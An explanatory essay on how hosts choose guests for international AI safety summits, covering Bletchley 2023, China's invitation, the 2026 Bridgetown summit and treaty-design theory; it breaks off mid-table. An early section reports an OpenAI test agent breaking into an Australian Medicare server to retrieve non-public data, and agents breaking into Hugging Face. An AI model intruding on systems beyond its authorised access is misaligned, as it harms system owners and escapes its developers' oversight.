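# Which countries to invite to an international AI safety summit, and whether AI can have a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency

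## What is an international AI safety summit, and what must its host decide?

An international AI safety summit is a meeting at which governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and seek a common response, usually with AI companies and researchers present. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations (UN) and the government of Barbados held one in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The host must decide whether to invite only "like-minded" states, which share political values and usually security ties, or also China, Russia and the many countries that build no advanced AI. Since 2023 governments have also argued over whether the meetings can lead to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons.

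These meetings are about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The UK government, which hosted the 2023 summit, used much the same definition in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In practice it meant large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and acknowledged that a different technology might one day replace them. Because the definition is relative, a promise governments make about "frontier AI" covers different models each year.

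Lawmakers who want a fixed cutoff have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above a compute threshold. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Frank also described general scepticism at Bletchley about open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Publication helps outside research, but nobody can recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous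 capability.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that run such tests on advanced models. Some have since renamed their institutes.

### Why the risks cross borders

In June 2026 the US company OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, had to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's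 public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server execute instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI found the intrusion in August, when its staff reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion by TechRadar's count, the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

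The damage seems to have been small. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the files held aggregate statistics and internal program data, and that the government believes the agent reached no personal information. The case is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic risk, but a test inside one company did reach a government server on another continent, and the government learned of it when the company chose to write to it.

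National governments can provide part of the remedy. In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted an urgent review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting when a model acts outside its developer's control. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told a parliamentary committee that the company's response was not good enough, and OpenAI added that it would support a disclosure law. Kwon said that live monitoring had since allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. These steps did not require a summit, but a disclosure law has most force over companies that want the country's customers, and not every country has Australia's market or security agencies.

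In a second incident, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival company Anthropic, told the same Australian committee that Anthropic had afterwards searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, so this reassurance also relied on a foreign company's search of its own records.

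The difficulty is greater for poorer countries. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, cited in a briefing reported by Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He added that many governments cannot test a model that somebody else has built. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that if an AI laboratory's agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the laboratory should pay, and that her government should be able to switch off what it has bought. A country of fewer than 300,000 people probably could not impose such terms on a supplier by itself.

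### Summits, networks, treaties and agencies

An international AI safety summit lasts a day or two and usually ends in a political statement. A government that later ignores the statement may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law.

A network connects the AI safety institutes of several countries. Between summits, their staff can run joint tests and compare methods. Each institute answers to its own government, and the network itself has no authority over any company.

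A treaty binds a state under international law once the state has consented to it, normally by ratifying it at home. Almost every country represented at Bletchley Park belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which touches on AI risk, so CSIS expected them to agree fairly easily on safety measures against dangerous biological agents. That convention has never had an inspectorate, so even when a treaty bans a class of weapons, there may be nobody to check that states comply. An agency can do that checking. It is a standing organisation with its own staff and budget, and whatever powers its member states have given it.

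On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched an appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking by agreed means that a party keeps its commitments) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal itself is a statement that binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global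 oversight of frontier AI models* explained.

The framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in Bridgetown is more modest. Gill described it as a basis on which countries can build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or regulation.

### The host's choices

A host must first decide the summit's purpose, since that largely determines which guests can contribute. In 2023 the British hosts focused on misuse of AI by bad actors and loss of human control over AI, and left bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums. The organisers in Bridgetown aimed to narrow the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to handle them, and devoted a roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

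The Bridgetown hosts kept military uses of AI off the agenda, which probably made it easier for rival powers to attend. Talks on the subject move slowly anyway, and negotiators in Geneva had just extended their discussions on autonomous weapons to 2028, Berliner Zeitung noted. The drawback was that the agenda excluded a danger Guterres raised at the summit. He warned that two countries and a limited number of companies held the capacity to weaponise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

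The host must then decide whom to invite, including guests from outside government. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, independent scientists can contradict them, and civil society groups speak for people whom AI systems affect. Places are limited, so the host must choose among them. Britain capped its event at around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. For the Bridgetown meeting, UN News expected about 150, while Berliner Zeitung put the figure at more than 250. That meeting was hybrid. Video links allow more people to take part than a room can hold, but remote guests miss the informal conversations. Many governments are still new to such meetings. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 had never taken part in an AI debate before.

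Whom a government sends matters almost as much as whether it sends anyone. Norway and Finland planned to send ministers to Bridgetown, the United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected "Chinese experts". A head of government can commit a state during the summit. A diplomat mostly restates a position and reports home, and an academic expert may not represent the government at all. "China took part" can therefore mean very different things. The invited government chooses its representative, and can always send somebody more junior than the host hoped for.

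A host can invite all guests to the plenary but only a few to technical or sensitive discussions. It can also give other governments a stake in the summit by letting them chair sessions. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the Bletchley roundtable on misuse, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November*.

Next, the host must decide who has to agree to the closing text. If all the attending states negotiate it, each can in effect block a sentence, but the result has the backing of them all. A summary the host issues as chair can be franker, but it commits nobody else. Britain did both in 2023. The countries agreed on a declaration, and the chair published its own account of the discussions (UK government, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The Bridgetown hosts planned no negotiated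 outcome and issued a call to action in their own name. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Norway and Finland wrote their call first and collected signatures afterwards, so they did not need to bargain over the wording. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 states and the European Commission, had signed it when it launched. Neither the United States nor China was among these first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. French President Emmanuel Macron invited companies to sign his Paris Call for AI Security alongside states. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had joined by the time of the Bridgetown summit. The text is voluntary, but he wants acceptance of its principles to become a condition of market access.

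Last, the host must decide what will outlast the meeting, which may be a date for the next summit, a fund, a scientific report or a secretariat. Events outside the host's control can affect this choice more than any other. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that in Bridgetown Guterres called on states to begin discussions on his framework. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold them to that deadline. He has also proposed a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the closing text names no donor.

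### Who counts as like-minded

In AI diplomacy, "like-minded states" mostly means the United States, its allies and other democracies. There is no official list of these states and no test for membership. A host who wants a list can use the membership of an existing group, such as the G7 group of large advanced economies or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but these groups have different members and serve other purposes.

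Governments with security ties already exchange intelligence, and they can discuss a weakness in a model without fearing that a rival will exploit it. By contrast, CSIS observed that with China present at Bletchley, discussion of cyberattacks seemed to be limited to non-state actors, even though many people in Washington who work on AI and cybersecurity regard China as a major concern.

Shared political values, however, are a poor guide to what a government wants done about AI. The first signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call included Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates as well as democracies such as Denmark, Germany and Canada, but not the United States or Britain. On an international institution, Norway was closer to the Emirates than to the United States, its main military ally. The label "like-minded" also irritates the governments it leaves out. Mottley complained in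 Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and a guest list restricted to the like-minded would exclude many of them, however exposed they are to the risk.

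## How did Britain choose the guests for the first summit in 2023?

Britain first planned the summit as a meeting of allies. The government announced it on 7 June 2023, shortly before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met President Biden in Washington. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised to bring together "key countries", technology companies and researchers, but named no guests. Sunak planned to stress in Washington that "likeminded allies and companies" should develop an international framework for safe AI. The announcement also ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, so a meeting of allies would leave out one of the two countries the government ranked higher.

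While Sunak's office was still talking only of inviting like-minded countries, senior Conservatives urged him to invite China, The Independent reported. They included Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee. Another such call followed on 18 July, in The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit in UK* (2023).

On 4 July, the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, asked Sunak whether the summit would be open to all nations, as the IAEA is. According to The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, he replied that it would gather people who were thinking about AI "in a similar way". He thought an alliance including China and Russia was a long way off, but it was sensible to talk to like-minded countries "in the first instance", which left him room to invite others later.

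### The GovAI workshop

After the June announcement, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on what the summit should try to achieve. The government did not help organise it. Garfinkel and Heim drew on the discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, but did not present their post as a consensus statement. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. Only one participant, Fynn Heide, a GovAI research scholar who follows Chinese AI policy, agreed to be named. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the group represented wider expert opinion.

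The participants' suggestions fell mainly under six aims:

1. States could make shared commitments and statements. As a minimum, they could acknowledge that extreme safety risks are a global priority.
2. States could prepare the ground for new international institutions, which might do research, develop standards or audit models.
3. Britain could present its own AI policies, such as its plans for model evaluation and licensing, and encourage other states to copy them.
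4. AI companies could make promises that commercial pressure would otherwise discourage, for example to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety or to pause development after certain evaluation results.
5. Demonstrations, discussions and press coverage could make governments and the public more aware of the risks.
6. Participants could commit themselves to annual summits and to working groups between them.

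The group disagreed about inviting China. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include it in productive talks, because the OECD, the G7 and meetings convened by Washington would probably exclude it and the UN might move too slowly. They also thought the timing mattered, because China was still forming its AI policy and would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write. Heide argued that the summit could influence China for the better. Garfinkel and Heim added that American controls on chip exports would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

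One participant opposed inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive. Other guests might lose enthusiasm, disagreements might multiply, and some subjects would be hard to discuss freely with Chinese officials in the room. Garfinkel and Heim thought that side meetings among fewer countries could partly solve this, and suggested asking the other likely guests for their views. Britain later adopted much the same arrangement, though their post may not have influenced the decision.

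### The invitation to China

On 24 August the government set the dates and the venue. Ministers mentioned "international governments" in the release on the website of Bletchley Park (2023) but did not say which. A week later the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged Britain to work with countries that "share liberal, democratic values" and to seek mutual protection against hostile users of AI, including states. This was more a proposal for a defensive partnership than for a guest list, but it was far from a call to invite China, as the headline of Bloomberg's *UK MPs Propose Allies Form AI Union to Guard Against Adversaries* (2023) suggests.

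Foreign Secretary James Cleverly announced in September that Britain had invited China. He argued that the government could not keep the public safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. He linked the decision to Britain's general policy on China, which James and Young of Reuters reported was to protect British institutions, align with partners and engage with Beijing where this served the national interest.

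The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing, and Sunak faced a backlash from Conservatives who disliked his engagement with China. In a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets, Cleverly defended the policy by saying that nobody could pretend China would not be active in AI. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden was still working out what role China would play at the summit. When an MP asked whether the government had invited the Chinese genomics company BGI, a minister replied that the government had considered national security in choosing invitees, according to Parallel Parliament.

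There is less evidence of objections from abroad. China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, accused Britain of "flip-flopping" under American pressure. It complained that China would therefore attend only "in some capacity", possibly on the sidelines, and said it was "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait for like-minded countries to decide. The newspaper had an obvious interest in portraying Britain as subordinate to the United States. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the invitation as "a very big call", but he only presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks before the summit, but still sent Vice President Kamala Harris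 and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to Britain, so any objection it had to China's presence was not strong enough to keep it away.

In late October Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to reconsider the invitation to China. Think tanks were more favourable to inviting it. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, supported including China, describing it as a leading AI country with detailed rules of its own. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote that the conversation had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences", as PoliticsHome reported.

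Sunak gave his main defence of inviting China at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He called this the right thing to do, though perhaps not the easy one. In July he had described the guests as like-minded, but he now justified China's invitation by its capability, without saying that it had come to share Britain's values.

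Even then, Sunak could not say with complete certainty that Chinese officials would come, although Dowden had said that Beijing had accepted, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). It was also unclear how senior they would be. Politico reported that London had invited President Xi Jinping in the hope of attracting a senior representative, according to an AFP article in The Star, *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023). Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology.

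### Who was on the list

The government described how it chose guests in general terms. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that it would invite a small number of countries, academics, civil society groups and companies that had "already done thinking in this area". In his October speech, Sunak mentioned the countries most advanced in using AI. CSIS described a broad group of countries from every region and income level. None of these criteria alone explains the whole list. Sunak's fits the United States and China, but it probably would not have led Britain to choose Rwanda ahead of, for example, Sweden, which was absent.

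The list that the UK government updated on 31 October contained 27 governments besides its own. Arranged by region, the countries were:

| Region | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | United Kingdom, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine | 9 |
| East, South and South-East Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
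| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 2 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 1 |

Seven multilateral organisations were also on the list, including the UN, the OECD and the European Commission, which represented the EU.

By CSIS's count, nine of the 28 countries did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on AI policy: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Britain could not have assembled this group simply by inviting the members of an existing organisation. Still, more than half of the countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia did not take part, and Brazil was the only guest from Latin America and the Caribbean.

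Russia was absent. The list of confirmed attendees does not show whether it was invited, and the British government does not appear to have published a reason for its absence. The most likely explanation is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine. Sunak's argument for China would also have been hard to apply to Russia, which had no company among the leading developers of frontier AI. Ukraine attended and signed the summit declaration, according to its Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety*.

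Some invited governments did not send their leaders. Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and the leaders of Canada, France and Germany were unlikely to attend, according to LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?*. Downing Street denied that world leaders were snubbing Sunak. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was one of the few heads of government who came.

Outside government, the list named 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. Chinese guests included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Trisha Ray, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, objected that the list had too many European and American research institutions. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, blamed this partly on an opaque process in which non-government guests learned a month or less before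 the summit that they could come. British visas took three weeks on average, and guests from poorer countries also had to find money for travel.

CSIS noted that most of the civil society organisations that had come for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies, told MPs that press reports had exaggerated the exclusion and that the groups at Bletchley did not all share one view of the risks. Both accounts can be true, since the invited groups could hold varied views even though many others were left out.

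### Which sessions China joined

China took part fully on the first day. Wu and Raimondo shared the stage at the opening plenary, where both spoke of cooperation. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, also noted two points of friction in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which some Western experts had begun to oppose. Wu also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which one American analyst took as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

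On the second day, Thursday 2 November, Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain declined to say why China was missing from the senior meeting, according to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023). Many observers assumed that he had stayed away or that the hosts had excluded him. On Friday the Chinese science ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. When journalists asked about his absence from the public events, the ministry referred them to the British organisers.

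Dowden hinted that a Chinese delegate could have been out of place at some of the meetings among like-minded states. This explanation is second-hand, from The AI Track, a website that summarises AI news, but it is consistent with the much fuller account Clifford gave MPs on 8 November.

According to Clifford's evidence in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), two meetings took place on Thursday. Sunak chaired one on security cooperation and testing AI models, for like-minded countries only. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan chaired the other, for ministers from all 28 countries. Clifford said China "participated fully" in Donelan's meeting and agreed there to a joint scientific report.

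Hall and Ray wrote that Wu attended "closed-door government leaders' meetings". If they meant Sunak's session, Clifford contradicted them. His account seems more reliable, because he helped organise the event and the Chinese ministry also referred to a ministerial meeting. An MP had understood that China refused to join the testing agreement, but Clifford denied any disagreement and said the hosts had never intended to discuss the agreement with China.

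According to Clifford, the testing agreement had the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia on one side and nine prominent developers of large language models on the other. The companies agreed to work with governments, including their security services, to test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. Governments would not necessarily receive a model's parameters, because at that stage Britain wanted access to the model in the form the public would use.

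Clifford explained China's exclusion mainly by jurisdiction. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so each government would be testing different products. This is a reasonable argument for separate testing, but a weaker one for keeping China out of a discussion of methods, especially when people in other countries can download open-weight models. His second reason was that the tests were intrusive and required "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", so trust may have mattered as much as jurisdiction.

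His claim that the format had not changed also needs qualification. He told the committee that the organisers had always intended to hold a separate session for like-minded countries. But he also said they added the ministerial track after realising how much the first day would leave undiscussed, and Dowden was still settling China's role in September. The hosts probably decided early to keep the testing talks among allies, and worked out the rest of China's programme later.

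### What the countries signed

The 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Britain opened the summit by publishing it, so officials must have settled the text beforehand, and the roundtables could hardly have influenced it. According to an AFP report in The Star, the signatories recognised an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks" through a joint effort. Clifford called the declaration the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and what its risks are. It covers harms to society and catastrophic dangers, such as AI helping a terrorist build a biological weapon.

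The declaration also set out a two-part agenda, which *AI Safety Summit 2023* quotes. The countries would identify safety risks of shared concern and build their "respective" risk-based policies. The word "respective" left each government free to write its own rules.

Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond a public statement. The 28 countries did not agree on a common testing regime or set up an international regulator. Britain had reportedly scaled back its ambitions for a new regulatory body because other governments showed little enthusiasm, and Donelan accepted that the summit was not meant to produce a blueprint for global legislation. Clifford said governments still disagreed about open-source models, about whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and about the place of countries that use AI but do not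 build it.

The scientific report was agreed separately, in Donelan's meeting on the second day. Each of the 28 countries would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the work. The panel would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and finish in time for the next summit, in South Korea about six months later. France agreed to host another after that.

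### What the guest list achieved

Sunak called the declaration a "landmark achievement". In a 9 November statement published by the UK Parliament, the government said the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" and that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. By a rough count, the claim about population was true only because China signed, since the other signatories had most of the world's economic output but less than half its people. However, a signatory's population is no guide to how its government will act, and one well-attended event is poor evidence of lasting British leadership.

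The broad guest list produced two results that a meeting of allies could not have. The United States and China signed the same description of the risks, and China and several developing countries gained the right to nominate experts to a scientific panel on the same terms as the United States. Neither result proves that China changed its policy. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that anyone who saw the two powers coming together at the summit would "miss the forest for the trees", because the United States was tightening its chip restrictions at the same time. Martin was more favourable and thought that no rules could be called global without China's signature, but he too found that the declaration and the testing agreement had little detail.

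Britain achieved several of GovAI's six aims. The full group agreed to a joint statement and to further summits. Britain also drew attention to the risks and presented its new AI Safety Institute, for which it needed an audience more than any particular guest. The scientific panel was at most a small step towards an international institution. The promises from AI companies came out of the smaller meeting and were voluntary. Clifford said a company could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

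GovAI's participants had hoped that inviting China early would let it help write the rules. At Bletchley, China co-signed general principles but had no say in the only arrangement for testing models before release. Clifford doubted that China would ever join the same testing regime, but hoped the two sides' standards would converge. He said China's controls on its own companies already seemed stricter than Western ones, but cautioned that he was no expert on them.

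## Does a smaller group of like-minded states reach deeper agreement?

At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed on general principles, while a smaller group of allies and companies agreed to test models before release. Political scientists call this pattern the broader–deeper trade-off, meaning that agreements with more members demand less of each one. Strictly, the trade-off exists only if some member would promise more when another state stays out. If it holds for AI, inviting China would get the host China's signature but weaken the promises everyone else makes.

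### Why leaving out reluctant states can help

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that agreements which start small tend to become deeper than those which start large. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains this reasoning with an example of eleven states that might be polluting the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the laxest. Members vote on a single limit that applies to all of them. Under simple majority rule, the middle member's preferred limit wins because no other limit can beat it in a head-to-head vote. If all eleven states join, they adopt the limit that state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 join, they adopt state 3's, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states once those states are willing to accept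 strict limits, so the agreement grows without becoming weaker.

However, the smaller agreement does not cover states 6 to 11, and a strict limit on a few polluters may leave the water dirtier than a mild limit on all of them.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, asked more generally when governments restrict membership. Their answers are conjectures that they did not derive formally and that may conflict with one another. They expect a smaller membership where states have strong reasons to cheat. If three states cooperate and one breaks the rules, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. They also expect a smaller membership where states are unsure what the others want, because a demanding entry requirement deters governments that do not share the group's aims. NATO, for example, requires candidates to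 meet political and military conditions. They expect a wider membership where states disagree over who gains most. Between two rivals, one side's gain is the other's loss, and adding members makes that conflict less stark and more bargains possible.

An AI agreement would have all these problems at once. A company could gain a great deal from a secret training run, and governments cannot be sure whether a rival wants safety or a lead. Both are good reasons to keep the group small, but the contest between the United States and China is a reason to enlarge it. The conjecture about entry requirements also suggests that "like-minded" is a poor criterion, since opening its companies' models to foreign testers would reveal more about a government's intentions than its political system does. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal add that excluded states might evade or undermine the rules, which is a practical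 reason for wide membership.

### When members can promise different things

Gilligan argues that the trade-off results from assuming that every member must accept the same limit. Suppose two states are eager to clean up a shared sea and a third is reluctant. The third wants to keep its own pollution high but doesn't want the other two to pollute more, so relaxing their limits would not attract it. The eager states can keep strict limits for themselves and offer the third a lax one, as long as that limit is lower than what the third would emit without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both allowed different levels for different countries. In a monetary union, by contrast, all members share one money supply, and European governments discussed letting a "hard core" go ahead without the rest.

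In Gilligan's numerical example, which has five states, a broader treaty is also a deeper one. Without a treaty, four of the states emit one unit of pollution each and the fifth emits two. One of the four proposes a treaty. If all five join, total emissions fall from six units to about 2.2, but if the fifth stays out, they fall only to about 3.5. The fifth state cuts its emissions by just a third, but this benefits the others so much that the proposer can ask more of them. The three that did not write the proposal cut by 89% instead of 67%.

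The result depends on two conditions that an AI agreement may not meet. In the model, no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. The fifth state would do best if the others made a treaty without it, but its refusal only prolongs the talks. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every invited state. The model also assumes that the amount a state wants to emit does not depend on what the others emit. With AI, what a state wants probably does depend on what others do, because a government that sees a rival's companies speed up will want its own to speed up too. Washington would find it hard to accept strict limits on American companies while Chinese companies faced lax ones, even if this arrangement left both countries safer.

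Separate terms also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that offering all states the same agreement is wasteful when their compliance costs differ, but that tailoring the terms requires many agreements, which multiplies negotiation costs.

Research on existing treaties does not support a simple rule. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that larger groups reach shallower first trade agreements because their members want such different things, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If this holds for AI, a first treaty would face the trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions.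 A large group might agree on exact rules for reporting AI incidents but none on who may train which models.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

A group that starts small will grow only if outsiders want to join, and often they are better off outside. A country that does nothing about climate change still benefits when others cut their emissions. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) shows that voluntary coalitions do badly as a result. In a simple version of his model with ten identical countries, the only stable outcome is five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level. As a coalition grows, it sets a higher price, so each member has more to gain from leaving.

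His remedy is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In general, he writes, a club works if there is a benefit to share, if each member gains after paying its dues, if the members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and if nobody wants to leave. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 world regions:

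- Without a tariff, no region joined at any price.
- At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 3% was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation.
- At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved nearly all of them.
- At $100, even a tariff of 10% did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, so many regions chose to pay that the average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target.

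Nordhaus estimated that a 4% tariff on non-members would change the effect of joining a climate club for the United States from a loss of $8.2 billion to a gain of $44.1 billion. Modest penalties can therefore enforce modest obligations but not very demanding ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a great power give up a lead in AI.

Unlike a club of democracies, Nordhaus's club is also open to any country that adopts the carbon price. In his simulations with tariffs, China and Russia each joined in 63% of cases. A club that admits only democracies can weaken China by withholding goods, but it cannot use those penalties to get China to join, because China cannot qualify. To get the effect Nordhaus describes, the club would have to admit countries based on their conduct, such as whether they accept outside testing.

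He did not model a catastrophic threshold, beyond which damage is unlimited, and noted that such a threshold would raise different problems for designing a club. Some of the worst AI risks may have one.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk from frontier AI is 100 points and that each country's contribution can be added up. A club of like-minded states produces 70 points and agrees to halve them, which removes 35. A wider group produces 95 points but agrees to cut only 30%, which removes 28.5. The club removes more risk, although it leaves out a large rival. The wider group would have to cut its risk by more than 35 ÷ 95, or about 37%, to remove more than the club.

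This comparison assumes that excluding the rival doesn't change its behavior. In the example, the rival contributes the 25 points by which the two groups differ. It may speed up because it fears a hostile coalition, or because the club's slower companies leave customers for it to win. If it raises its contribution by a fraction *r*, the club's net reduction is 35 − 25*r*. When *r* reaches 0.26, the club loses its advantage, and at 1.4 its net reduction is zero. If the members instead withhold chips from the rival and lower its contribution by a fifth, the total reduction rises from 35 to 40. Much of the dispute about a club of democracies concerns whether exclusion would speed up the rival or slow it down.

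Gilligan's idea of different obligations would let the club's members keep their cut of 50% while the rival accepts a cut of only 10%. The reduction would then be 37.5 points, more than either original agreement achieves, but the members would have to be willing to make a percentage cut five times as large as the rival's.

Some dangers depend on the weakest contribution rather than the total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this "weakest-link" problem with an island where each resident builds one section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines whether the island floods, so raising the others does not help. Suppose that the danger from AI likewise depends only on the least careful capable developer, and that every developer starts at a danger level of 100. If a small club of states halves its developers' levels to 50 but a capable rival outside it stays at 100, the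 overall danger is still 100. If a wider group that includes every developer able to build a dangerous model cuts levels by 30%, the overall danger falls to 70.

| Illustrative case | Reduction by the club | Reduction by the wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up, rival does not react | 35 | 28.5 |
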